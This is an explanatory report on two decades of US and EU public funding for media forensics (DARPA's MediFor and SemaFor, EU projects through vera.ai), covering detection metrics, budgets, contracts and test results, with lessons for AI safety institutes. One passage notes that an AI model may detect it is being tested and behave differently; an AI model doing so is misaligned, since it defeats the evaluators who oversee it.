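# What two decades of state-funded media forensics suggest for AI safety institutes

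## Media forensics, its public funders and AI safety institutes

Media forensics is the analysis of a photograph, video, sound recording or text to determine whether, where and how someone altered or generated it. Investigators have analyzed recorded evidence in this way since the 1980s, but *Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field by ten of its researchers, dates its rise as a separate research subject to the late 1990s, when personal digital devices spread. Usually the analyst has only the file itself, with no watermark or digital signature added by its maker to authenticate it.

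Governments in the United States and Europe have paid for much of the research in media forensics, at first through small university grants and later through large programs. Since late 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. On the surface, their work resembles media forensics, which has a record of about twenty years.

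### Four tasks

Suppose a photograph of a street protest is going around online, and one man in the crowd is holding a rifle. Detection is the task of determining whether anyone altered or generated the picture. A detector is a program that scores a file for how likely it is to be manipulated or machine-made. Localization is the task of finding which part of the picture changed, and its result is a map. *Exposing Digital Forgeries by Detecting Duplicated Image Regions* (Popescu and Farid, 2004) gave an early example of localization. It described a program that searched for patches copied from one part of a photograph and pasted over another, typically to hide a person or an object, and drew the matching patches in different shades of gray.

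The terms "attribution" and "characterization" owe their present meaning largely to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *SemaFor*, the public page of DARPA's second forensics program, defines attribution as inferring whether a file originates from a particular organization or individual, and characterization as reasoning about whether someone made or manipulated the file for malicious purposes. Detection and localization would give the same results whether the rifle came from a satirist or a propaganda office, but characterization should give different ones.

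The list of tasks was different in 2009. In *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods*, a final report to the US Air Force, Fridrich (2009) divided digital forensics into six tasks. Three were to determine what class of device made an image, whether a specific camera took it, and which images in a group came from the same camera. The other three were to recover the harmless processing a file had gone through, find malicious changes, and explain odd features. Attribution in those years mostly meant identifying a camera by the faint noise pattern its sensor leaves in its pictures. None of the six tasks dealt with the intent of whoever altered the file.

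Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. Many manipulations are benign, as DARPA noted in describing its first forensics program, since people edit pictures for fun or for art. A correct detection can therefore be of no interest to anyone. A genuine, unaltered photograph can also deceive people if its caption is false. Barni and colleagues cite such cases as one reason researchers began to compare images with the text around them. Purpose is the hardest of the four to determine from a file, because most of the evidence for it is outside the file.

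### How to score a detector

A detector gives each file a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a file counts as suspect. The detection rate (also written as Pd or CD in program documents) is the share of fakes that the detector flags at that threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine files that it wrongly flags.

A detector might, for example, give each of 100 genuine files and 100 fakes a score from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 80 of the fakes and 20 of the genuine files, so its detection rate is 80 percent and its false alarm rate is 20 percent. If a more cautious user raises the threshold to 0.8, the same detector flags 50 fakes and 2 genuine files, for rates of 50 and 2 percent. Because both rates depend on the threshold, readers can learn almost nothing about a detector from its detection rate without the matching false alarm rate.

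Two other measures do not require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector. Joining the two points above with straight lines to each other and to the corners of the plot (flag nothing, flag everything) gives an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly drawn fake scores higher than a randomly drawn genuine file, with ties counting half. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine files it wrongly flags, so lower is better. In the example, it is 20 percent, at a threshold of 0.5.

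Both measures are useful for ranking detectors, but they don't account for how common fakes are. Suppose a newsroom uses the detector, which has an AUC of 0.84, to check 10,000 files, of which 100 are fake. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 80 fakes and 1,980 genuine files, so about 4% of its alarms are correct. At 0.8, it flags 50 fakes and 198 genuine files, so about 20% are correct.

Early tests were too small to settle such matters. In the 2006 paper *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan of Binghamton University in New York State tested their method on six forgeries they had made themselves. It identified all six after they marked the suspect region by hand. They then ran an automatic search on 81 genuine photographs, but excluded 17 because the search had settled on regions of pure black or white, where the method cannot work. The method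 wrongly flagged two of the remaining 64, a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. With so few photographs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 11 percent, and this estimate does not cover the kind of picture the researchers excluded.

### Who paid

Before 2011, American funding for media forensics came in separate grants from a handful of agencies, as the acknowledgements in early papers show. Popescu and Farid, of Dartmouth College, thanked the National Science Foundation (NSF) for two awards, the private Sloan Foundation for a fellowship, and a domestic preparedness office in the Department of Homeland Security. Lukáš and colleagues thanked the Air Force Research Laboratory.

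Hany Farid's curriculum vitae, which is in the records of the US Congress, adds the sums. Farid (2019) lists five government grants between 2000 and 2007 with tampering or forensics in their titles:

- $250,000 in 2000 and $690,000 in 2003 from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department
- $125,000 in 2005 from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, in the same department
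- $380,000 in 2006 from the Air Force
- $255,000 in 2007 from Homeland Security

That makes $1.7 million over eight years for one of the field's leading groups. Adobe, whose Photoshop was the usual tool for forgery, also gave a total of $110,000 between 2004 and 2008, and Microsoft gave money in several of those years.

The Air Force was the main sponsor at Binghamton University, and it came to forensics partly through steganalysis, the search for messages hidden inside innocent-looking files. Hiding such messages is called steganography. Binghamton's *$1.1 million award Air Force grant to support digital-detection lab* announced a 17-month steganalysis project under Jessica Fridrich. Steganalysis and forensics both look for slight disturbances in an image that the eye cannot see, and Barni and colleagues report that many techniques passed from one to the other. Fridrich's Air Force project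 from 2006 to 2008 still had steganography in its title, but its objectives were forensic: identify cameras, find tampering, and deliver working code to the Air Force and the FBI. Grantome lists a further $300,000 from the NSF for 2008 to 2010, for work that included large-scale tests on images from more than 1,000 cameras.

Other groups drew on the same sources of funding. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave K. J. Ray Liu and Min Wu a three-year grant to study the traces that devices and processing leave in media, according to the University of Maryland's *Liu and Wu Awarded AFOSR Grant for Media Forensics*. Mobility Engineering's *Some Advances in Digital-Image Forensics* reports that Nasir Memon and Husrev Sencar in Brooklyn worked on tampering for the Air Force Research Laboratory. These documents identify the funders but do not provide a total for the field. They show law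 enforcement and the military buying research from individual professors, with no sign of a common plan. The researchers also made their own test material. Popescu and Farid tested their program on 100 pictures from a single model of Nikon camera, after pasting a random square into each.

The larger programs came afterwards.

| Years | Program | Who paid | What it set out to do |
|---|---|---|---|
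| 2000–2010 | Separate US university grants | Justice Department, Homeland Security, NSF, Air Force | Find edits in photographs and video; match pictures to cameras |
| 2011–2014 | REWIND | European Union | Reconstruct the processing history of audio and visual files |
| 2016–2018 | InVID | European Union | Help journalists verify video from social media |
| 2016–2020 | MediFor (Media Forensics) | DARPA | Assess the integrity of images and video automatically, on one platform |
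| 2018–2021 | WeVerify | European Union | Help journalists and fact-checkers verify content in several media |
| from 2020 | SemaFor (Semantic Forensics) | DARPA | Detect, attribute and characterize fakes across text, images, audio and video |
| 2022–2025 | vera.ai | European Union | Build AI tools for verification with journalists and fact-checkers |

Sources disagree on when the REWIND project ran. The Universidade de Vigo's *REVerse engineering of audio-VIsual coNtent Data (REWIND)* gives its dates as May 2011 to April 2014. *REWIND*, the page of its coordinator, Politecnico di Milano, gives a start date of May 2012 and a duration of 23 months. Ferrara, Bianchi and colleagues (2012) credited REWIND with supporting their finished research, which fits the earlier start better.

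The programs of 2016 began before deepfakes appeared and made the field famous. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) dates the launch of DARPA's MediFor to that year, and the program's public description refers to image and video editing software and "automated manipulation algorithms". According to Barni and colleagues, the first deepfake video, in which a neural network supplied the fake face, dates from autumn 2017, so MediFor's researchers met this new kind of forgery about a third of the way through the program. Grants had also grown. In 2016 Farid was a co-investigator on a single DARPA grant of $929,000, more than half the combined total of his five earlier forensics grants.

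In 2004 Popescu and Farid had "little doubt" that forgers would find a way around each of their techniques, but hoped that a growing set of tools would make it hard to evade them all at once. DARPA later built SemaFor on much the same reasoning. A forger has to get every detail of meaning right, down to a pair of matching earrings, while the defender needs to find only one or a few mistakes. This reasoning holds only if forgers keep making mistakes that detectors can find, which depends on how fast the generators improve.

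### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, for dangerous abilities or behavior. It might test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether the model deceives its users. The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in the days around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to there. The declaration gave developers of the most capable models the primary responsibility for the models' safety, and it called for evaluation, testing and an international research network. Japan, Singapore and others founded institutes in 2024. Britain renamed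 its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had run the tests of MediFor's detectors.

Media forensics programs and AI safety institutes both use public money to measure a technology that private firms improve faster than the tests improve. Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar point about AI models, writing that new abilities often arrive before comprehensive safety measures and that research falls short of what regulators want to rely on. They were summarizing a workshop organized by Google and two universities, so this is the judgment of well-placed people rather than a measurement. If the two situations are alike, the institutes should be able to learn from how forensics programs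 divided their money, guarded their test data and handed over their tools.

The likeness between media forensics programs and AI safety institutes is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, which a photograph cannot do. Forensic analysts have only the finished file and have usually never met the forger, while an institute deals with a few known companies that can let it examine a model before release or refuse. The forensics programs also paid researchers to build the detectors they scored, whereas an institute mostly scores models that other organizations built and hope to sell.

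## How DARPA organized its two forensics programs

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It publishes a call for proposals, chooses outside teams (which it calls performers), and pays them under contract for a few years. In both forensics programs, some performers built detectors and others made fakes to test the detectors, so DARPA also needed someone with no stake in which team did well to score the results.

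### MediFor

DARPA announced a meeting for would-be applicants to its Media Forensics program in September 2015. Few commercial tools existed, and analysts relied so heavily on their own experience that DARPA called the work "more art than science", according to Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015). On September 29, DARPA issued the call for proposals under program manager David Doermann, giving applicants eight weeks to respond. The call, reproduced in HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), aimed to "level the playing field, which currently favors the image manipulator". According to DARPA's program page, *Media Forensics*, existing tools were fragile, did not scale, and covered only some aspects of authentication, and no platform handled the whole process.

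*2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) describes how DARPA divided the work. Some teams built "integrity indicators", detectors that each look for a particular kind of inconsistency. Others wrote software to combine the results of many indicators into an overall judgment. PAR Government Systems, a contractor in Rome, New York, produced the test fakes with the National Center for Media Forensics in Denver and four other organizations. The Air Force Research Laboratory handled the contracts, and NIST designed and scored the tests. Judging by the team names, no organization both made test fakes and entered a detector in the 2020 evaluation.

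The detector teams were large. Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* describes one that drew on seven universities and included Mauro Barni, first author of the history of the field cited earlier. Twelve teams entered the 2020 image detection test, although three of them used the name of the software company Kitware and three used that of an institute at the University of Southern California.

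DARPA wanted the teams to cover three types of integrity, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. Digital integrity concerns traces in the pixels and compression. Physical integrity concerns whether shadows, reflections and perspective obey the laws of physics, and semantic integrity concerns whether the content agrees with other information about the event. The tools were meant to produce a number that let users filter and rank large amounts of media. Matt Turek, the DARPA manager who went on to lead SemaFor, compared such tools to spam filters and said the public would still need policy measures and healthy skepticism.

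When NIST started, there were no benchmark data sets and no record of how well existing methods worked, as Fiscus and Guan reported in *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (2020). The teams' techniques were too different for a single test, so NIST offered six tasks, which ranged from finding edits to reconstructing which image came from which. After a trial data set in 2016, it held an evaluation every year from 2017 to 2020.

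The division of labor caused a practical problem. At first, teams ran their detectors on their own computers and sent NIST only the results, but the teams assigned to combine detectors needed the detectors themselves. In 2018 the company Data Machines tested a system for accepting detectors as containers, which are software packages that can run on someone else's machine. NIST used containers for more tasks in 2019 and 2020. In SemaFor, DARPA required every detection team to deliver its detectors in containers from the start.

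### What MediFor cost

DARPA's yearly budget requests to Congress include a line for MediFor. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) and *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018).

| Fiscal year | Budget book of May 2017 | Budget book of February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.0 | – |
| 2017 | 22.5 (planned) | 19.1 |
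| 2018 | 28.9 (requested) | 28.9 |
| 2019 | – | 23.0 (requested) |

The press reported a higher rate of spending. Futurism, a news site, cited the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation in writing that DARPA had spent $68 million on digital forensics in two years. The program had another two years to run at that point, so the report dates from about 2018. The budget lines for 2017 and 2018 total only $48 million. Most likely, someone added the three figures in the 2017 book, which total $68.4 million but cover three fiscal years and include planned spending. The mistake is easy to make because federal fiscal year 2016 began in October 2015, before the program had any teams, so three years of budgets paid for little more than two years of work.

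MediFor's four budget lines add up to about $88 million, using the revised figure for 2017 and the requested figure for 2019. The total excludes fiscal 2020, when NIST ran the last evaluation.

The two books also show how DARPA reacted to deepfakes. In May 2017, DARPA planned to spend fiscal 2018 countering new editing technology and finding manipulation in noisy or heavily compressed files. By February 2018, a few months after the first deepfake video, it had added "synthetic media created using generative adversarial techniques", meaning fakes made by a generator trained against a detector. The budget for the year stayed at $28.879 million, so the teams took on this new kind of forgery with money DARPA had requested for earlier kinds.

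Contact with users seems to have fallen behind schedule at the same time. The 2017 plan called for "selected government users" to try out the platform in fiscal 2018. In the later book, the 2018 tests used "realistic research data", and tests on operational data moved to 2019. DARPA said it requested less for 2019 because development was winding down and the focus was shifting to testing how useful the tools were to agencies that might adopt them.

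### The case for a second program

DARPA published its call for SemaFor on August 23, 2019, while MediFor was still running. Most detectors at the time looked for statistical regularities in pixels, sound or word choice that differ between genuine and fake files. In the call, reproduced in HigherGov's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019), DARPA wrote that these statistical detectors had been successful but were "quickly becoming insufficient", because a forger could often fool them with modest additional data, computing power or programming.

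Generators learned patterns from data and were prone to errors of meaning. DARPA expected that a broad set of programs that looked for such errors would put forgers at the disadvantage described earlier, because a single mistake could expose a fake. The whole design of SemaFor follows from this asymmetry argument.

Suppose a fake news story contains 20 details that a program can check, and the generator gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the generator's error rate falls to 1 percent per detail, that chance drops to about 18 percent. The defender's advantage shrinks quickly as generators improve, even if every check works perfectly.

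Checks are imperfect, and their errors add up in the same way. If each of the 20 checks wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine stories, together they flag 18 percent. For an overall false alarm rate of 10 percent, each check could wrongly flag only one genuine story in 200. A single inconsistency is enough to expose a fake only if genuine stories almost never appear inconsistent. DARPA anticipated this problem. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a slide presentation for prospective applicants, Turek (2019) asked for ways to recognize when a program had misread a picture or a recording, since a misreading can look like a contradiction.

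DARPA defined "semantic" broadly. Its *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) included words, signs, objects and sounds, the relationships among them, and their relationships to the real world. The agency wanted to move beyond low-level traces such as sensor noise, which it considered fairly easy for a skilled forger to mask. It would not accept proposals that used sensor noise at all, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for Semantic Media Detection Concepts* (2019). Sensor noise was the basis of the method that Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan had developed with Air Force money in the 2000s. The program still included statistical detection. Turek's sketch of the system had detectors that examine one medium at a time, and DARPA planned to reuse some of MediFor's research.

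DARPA did not expect to catch everything. It told applicants that they need not cover all possible inconsistencies, and that it was especially interested in those that a forger could overcome only with much more data, computing power or programming. Farid had described a similar goal for forensics to the Canadian broadcaster. He expected that forgers could always make a convincing fake, but that good forensics would make doing so slower, harder and riskier, and require more skill.

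### Four technical areas

SemaFor had four technical areas, and each proposal could address only one. The table lists the eleven lead organizations that DARPA (2021) announced that March, with contract values for the five whose values are public.

| Technical area | Work | Lead organizations | Known contract values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, attribution and characterization | Build the algorithms | Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International, University of California, Berkeley | Kitware $11.9 million; SRI $11 million |
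| Explanation and integration | Combine the results in one working system | Lockheed Martin | $37.2 million by August 2024 |
| Evaluation | Make and collect test data, run the tests | PAR Government Systems | $11.9 million |
| Challenge curation | Supply new kinds of fakes and predict threats | Accenture Federal Services, Google with Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, Systems & Technology Research | Systems & Technology Research $4.8 million |

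Turek illustrated the work of the detection teams with an invented news story. The text, supposedly by Bob Smith of NewsWire, describes a violent crowd protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day. The accompanying media also show a protest, but in the recording a speaker welcomes people on a "beautiful spring day" to cheers, and nothing outside the text supports the word "violent". A detection algorithm would flag these contradictions. An attribution algorithm would find that Smith normally writes about technology, that the vocabulary points to a different author, and that NewsWire uses pictures differently. A characterization algorithm would label the story malicious based on the contradictions, the unsupported word and the false source.

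In this example, the verdicts on intent and authenticity depend on much the same evidence. Turek defined malicious intent as falsifying media to create a negative reaction in the real world, for instance to make a story more polarizing and more likely to spread. A careless reporter could produce several of the same contradictions without that purpose. Characterization was also the least developed of the three tasks. In a list of the abilities DARPA wanted, Turek marked all those under characterization as absent from existing technology, while several under detection already existed in a limited form.

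To make the output of four competing teams usable for analysts, Lockheed Martin had to merge their scores into one, reconcile different kinds of evidence in a single explanation, and rank files so that analysts saw the most important first. It also had to deliver a stable prototype before each evaluation, supply the computers that ran the detectors, and look for agencies that might adopt the system. DARPA expected the main users to be intelligence agencies, the police and parts of the Defense Department, though social media platforms might also use it. DARPA focused the program on English.

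Turek made supplying new fakes a separate job, which it had not been in MediFor. He had good reason to, since eight new kinds of synthetic media had appeared between May 2018 and May 2019, according to one of his slides, including fake rental advertisements, fake résumés and videos with replaced dialogue. NVIDIA was to provide generators and advice on how new hardware would affect them. Google was to describe the threats to large internet platforms, and New York University was to provide a link to media companies. Accenture would assess whether the system could work at the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation.

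### Conflict-of-interest rules

Turek's strictest rule barred the evaluator from working on detection or integration, because of what he called "an inherent conflict of interest". Suppliers of fakes could also build detectors, but only under a plan for managing the conflict, since a team that knows the flaws in its own fakes could tune a detector to find exactly those. The question hardly arose in practice, because no organization led teams in more than one of the four areas.

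DARPA applied a weaker rule to detection and integration. It would not give both awards to the same institution, but it allowed the main contractor in one area to be a subcontractor in the other.

These rules determined who could hold which contract, but the evaluator and the detection teams still worked together day to day. Detection teams were to suggest data sets and test scenarios and help design the evaluations. PAR had to coordinate with them on which authors and news organizations would appear in the test data, because an algorithm cannot recognize an author's style without samples. Turek asked applicants for the evaluator's job how they would keep the teams' support and protect the integrity of the tests, two aims that can conflict.

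SemaFor's evaluator was also less independent than MediFor's in one respect. In MediFor, PAR and its partners made the fakes, and NIST, a permanent government laboratory, scored the detectors. For SemaFor, DARPA had PAR lead both jobs. PAR had no detector of its own to favor, but it was a company under contract to DARPA, whose program it was evaluating.

### Contracts

DARPA refused to tell applicants how it would divide the money among the four areas, so the individual contracts are the best guide to its priorities. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat false information* lists PAR's evaluation contract at $11.9 million, Kitware's detection contract at the same amount, and SRI's detection contract at $11 million. If the other two detection teams, Purdue and Berkeley, received similar amounts, DARPA spent about a quarter as much on evaluation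 as on building detectors.

Lockheed Martin, the integrator, received the most. An order of $19.3 million in August 2024 brought its total to $37.2 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024). Before that order, its contract was already worth $17.9 million, one and a half times Kitware's. The smallest known award, $4,849,836, went to Systems & Technology Research, one of the suppliers of fakes, according to SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024). The five contracts total about $77 million. This is not directly comparable with MediFor's $88 million, which is the sum of annual budgets for a whole program, but it makes it likely that SemaFor was at least as large.

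DARPA's contracting was slow compared with how fast the technology changed. Applicants had until November 21, 2019, and DARPA advised them to assume a start 150 to 180 days later, in April or May 2020. Kitware won its contract on July 29 and Systems & Technology Research on August 7, almost a year after the call. The eight new kinds of fakes on Turek's list appeared over about the same length of time.

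### Phases, targets and hackathons

Turek planned SemaFor in phases of 18, 18 and 12 months, with an evaluation every eight months, which allowed for six in four years. The teams were to have a dry run after the first six months. He gave applicants the targets below, where the percentages for detection and attribution are detection rates at a given false alarm rate. For attribution, a detection means catching a false claim about who made the file.

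| Task | Existing performance that Turek cited | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting manipulation | People: 60% of deepfakes. Images: 80% at 10% false alarms, or a 20% equal error rate. Audio: 4% equal error rate. Recognizing names and other entities in text: 90% F1 | 80% at 10% | 85% at 8% | 90% at 5% |
| Attribution | Identifying cameras: 78% at 10% | 80% at 10% | 85% at 8% | 90% at 5% |
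| Prioritization for analysts | Judging the sentiment of a text: 70–80% F1 | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 85% accuracy |

F1 combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Prioritization meant sorting files by degree of malice. Several of the baselines come from different problems, such as recognizing names in a text or telling angry reviews from friendly ones, and scores on those tasks don't measure how well a system detects fake text or malice. DARPA had no direct baseline for its most novel tasks, so it set those targets largely by judgment.

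The first target for detection was no higher than what Turek already credited to image detectors, but the material made it difficult. Teams were to start with single news articles and social media posts that might combine text, images, audio and video. Later they would face technical material, such as a state's propaganda about its missiles, and groups of articles about one event. DARPA (2019) promised "increasingly difficult challenge problems" when it launched the program. Because the media grew more complex as the targets rose, the three percentages are not directly comparable. A team that scored 80 percent throughout would have missed the later targets but could still have improved a great deal.

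The final target was ambitious compared with MediFor's results. The program's best image detector in 2020 caught about 44 percent of fakes at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. But a detector that met the final target would still have left analysts with many false alarms. In the earlier example of a newsroom with 100 fakes among 10,000 files, a detector that met the phase 1 target would flag 80 fakes and 990 genuine files, so about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. At the phase 3 target, it would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine files, and 15 percent would be correct. These false alarms explain why DARPA made prioritization a task with its own targets.

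Between evaluations, the teams met at hackathons, each about a week long. Lockheed Martin was to host them, and the suppliers of fakes were to bring problems that reflected the latest generators. DARPA expected every detection team to attend them all. Unlike in the evaluations, the suppliers discussed the problems with the detection teams beforehand to make sure everyone understood them. The hackathons let DARPA put a new kind of fake in front of its researchers without waiting for the next formal test or rewriting a contract. MediFor had no such mechanism when deepfakes appeared partway through the program.

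### The end of the contracts

MediFor ended with NIST's 2020 evaluation, after which NIST planned to continue with tests open to anyone. SemaFor's contracts followed the four-year plan at first. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that PAR was due to finish in June 2024 and SRI a month later. In March 2024 DARPA (2024) announced AI FORCE, a series of public challenges in detecting AI-generated images, and called on companies, media organizations and outside developers to help develop and deploy defenses. Lockheed Martin's last order gave it until October 2026 to finish the prototype, and DARPA hired another contractor, Aptima, to bring the technology to market, as Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports.

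## How the EU and European governments funded forensics

The European Commission has funded media forensics differently from DARPA. It publishes a topic, groups of organizations propose their own projects on it, and the winners carry out their proposals.

### From a topic to a grant

The Commission first publishes a work programme, which sets out the research it will fund over the next year or two. The programme contains calls for proposals, divided into topics. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, defines a topic as a specific subject with a described scope and an expected impact. Universities, companies and, in this field, news organizations then form consortia and write proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, and the Commission signs grant agreements with the consortia that wrote the best ones.

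The grant agreement fixes the budget, the length of the project (usually about three years) and a list of deliverables, which are reports, data sets or software with due dates. vera.ai, the most recent project in the line described below, had a 36-month grant that began on September 15, 2022. Two of its final reports were due on the last day of the grant, and one reached the Commission a day late and the other almost four weeks late. A project officer at the Commission monitors the work, and the Commission reviews it with outside experts after each reporting period. vera.ai's last reporting period lasted 18 months. Partners who want to continue the work after a grant ends have to win a new grant through another call for proposals.

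The type of grant determines how much of the cost the EU covers. InVID and WeVerify were "innovation actions", meant for work close to practical use, while vera.ai was a "research and innovation action", which leaves more room for early research. CORDIS's *Cyfrowe rozwiązanie pomaga w walce z dezinformacją w sieci*, the Polish version of its page on WeVerify, lists costs of €568,750 for the coordinator, a company in Sofia, and an EU contribution of €398,125. The EU share was exactly 70 percent, so the company had to find the rest itself. The plan for WeVerify included a paid version of its open-source platform for newsrooms, which would give such a company a product to sell.

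### REWIND, InVID and WeVerify

REWIND received its money from FET Open, an EU scheme for exploratory research in which applicants chose their own subject. Its partners observed that recording, compressing and editing a file each leave a "footprint", and they promised to use these footprints to reconstruct the file's history without access to the original. According to a press release on CORDIS, the participants were the German audio institute Fraunhofer IDMT and universities in Brazil, Italy, Spain and the UK. By early 2014 Fraunhofer had a program that took about five seconds to find a 10-second original sequence inside a 30-second piece of music, and planned to show the program at a trade fair that March. The partners wanted the research to lead to practical tools, but they were all research organizations.

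The InVID project, which brought in newsrooms, ran from January 2016 to December 2018, according to DW, the German international broadcaster and one of the project's partners. CORDIS lists it under "industrial leadership". The partners promised a platform that would authenticate newsworthy videos from social media and help newsrooms get permission to use them. DW, the French news agency AFP and the Austrian agency APA were to test it. *Verification of Social Media Video Content for the News Industry* (2018), an InVID leaflet for potential customers, also lists the Greek research center CERTH, the University of Lleida and several software companies.

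In July 2017, halfway through the grant, the partners released a browser extension now called the Verification Plugin. Its most popular analysis tool extracts still frames from a video so that the user can search the web for earlier copies. Even without a detector, this search often shows that someone has reused old footage with a false caption.

WeVerify followed from 2018 to 2021. Its partners promised to check content across several media, analyze how it spread on social networks, and build a public database of known fakes on a blockchain. Journalists at DW and AFP were to test the results, along with the nonprofit EU DisinfoLab and the more than 2,700 people who already used the plugin built under the earlier InVID grant. CORDIS's *Wider and Enhanced Verification for You* lists the verification platform's software among the project's deliverables, and EU DisinfoLab reported 71,000 monthly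 users of the plugin.

WeVerify also built a deepfake video detector, but the partners gave only about 80 testers access and advised them not to rely on it in published work because it produced false alarms.

The series of projects from REWIND to vera.ai has gaps. About 20 months passed between the end of REWIND and the start of InVID, and at least eight between WeVerify and vera.ai. AFP and DW took part in InVID, WeVerify and vera.ai. REWIND is more loosely connected to these three, mainly by its subject, although Fraunhofer IDMT worked on REWIND and later built vera.ai's speech detector.

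### How vera.ai worked with fact-checkers

vera.ai had 14 partners. Its coordinator, Akis Papadopoulos of CERTH, counted eight research organizations, two companies, two news and fact-checking providers, an NGO and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in a presentation, Papadopoulos (2025), *vera.ai*. The British and Swiss governments added money of their own. The partners promised detectors for images, video, audio and text that would keep adapting as disinformation changed. They planned to achieve this through a "fact-checker-in-the-loop approach", according to the project's description on AI4Europe, an EU platform for AI research.

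In the first year, the partners surveyed journalists and held design workshops to learn what journalists needed. From October 2023 to July 2025, the partners ran six cycles of testing, described in *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025). AFP added new detectors to the plugin, which it maintains. Fact-checkers and journalists tried the detectors on files they were investigating, and AFP reported the failures to the developers, who retrained or changed the detectors. During the cycles, 443 people from outside the consortium registered as testers. They had to register partly because AFP did not want forgers to practice against the detectors.

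AFP released each detector in stages, first to its own developers, then to the rest of the consortium, and finally to registered users. If a detector gave too many false alarms, AFP kept it at an early stage. A companion report, *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025), describes these stages.

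Testers in the first cycle reported that a detector often gave different scores to different copies of the same picture. In January 2024 the partners collected hundreds of copies of several images from social media and confirmed that detection became less reliable over time, as people resized the pictures and their quality fell. They decided to store every image that a detector scored at 0.70 or higher, so that the plugin can show the earlier result when a user later submits a degraded copy that scores low. AFP released this feature that October. However, the plugin will also show a stored false alarm to the next person who checks a similar picture, and the partners had only partly solved this problem when the grant ended.

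The loop let the consortium respond to events not foreseen in the proposal. Image generators such as Midjourney became popular just after the project began, and the partners tested detectors for generated images in all six cycles. When X, formerly Twitter, cut off access to its data in July 2023, the plugin's tool for analyzing social networks stopped being useful, and the partners rebuilt it to work with data that users capture themselves.

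### What vera.ai's tests found

The early image tests were small. In late 2024, AFP ran several detectors on 34 genuine and 33 generated pictures. LDM, a detector from the University of Naples Federico II, flagged none of the genuine pictures, while three others flagged four, six and nine of them. Zero false alarms in 34 pictures is still compatible with an underlying false alarm rate of about 8 percent.

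In the last cycle AFP used 336 genuine images and 535 fakes, mostly from a collection by the American nonprofit TrueMedia. Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, then tested the detectors on 2,691 images in July and August 2025. The table gives the percentages of images that each detector flagged at a score threshold of 0.70.

| Detector | Developer | AFP: fakes | AFP: genuine | Viginum: fakes | Viginum: genuine |
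|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | Naples | 17 | 0.9 | 20 | 2 |
| ITW RINE | CERTH | 52 | 2.6 | 53 | 3 |
| ITW SPAI | CERTH | 51 | 5.7 | 55 | 6 |
| DINO-multiGen | Naples | 65 | 5.7 | 65 | 5 |
| B-Free | Naples | 67 | 14 | 66 | 14 |

The two tests gave very similar results, but they are not independent, because Viginum's images included the whole TrueMedia collection. Both also leave out part of what a user would experience. In Viginum's test, the service returned an error instead of a score for 12.6 percent of requests to the Naples detectors and 4.3 percent of requests to CERTH's. The highest AUC Viginum calculated was 0.89, for the two CERTH detectors.

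LDM was the main detector available to ordinary users. AFP preferred it because it rarely flagged genuine pictures, even though it missed about four fakes in five. AFP's testers doubted that its three false alarms were errors. All three pictures were heavily pixelated, and the testers could not establish where they came from. They had not finished checking the other detectors' false alarms in the same way, so LDM's lead may be slightly overstated.

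LDM was a sensible choice for exposing fakes, but some journalists used the plugin to support claims that pictures were genuine. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated. An American academic project's detector also misclassified the photograph as AI-generated, and the project took 24 hours to retract the result. One of vera.ai's experimental detectors made the same mistake, but AFP had not released it. France 24's fact-checkers then cited the result from the plugin's public version as a clue that the picture was genuine. In Viginum's test, LDM gave no alarm for 98 percent of genuine pictures and 80 percent of fakes. At those rates, the absence of an alarm raises the odds that a picture is genuine by a factor of only about 1.2.

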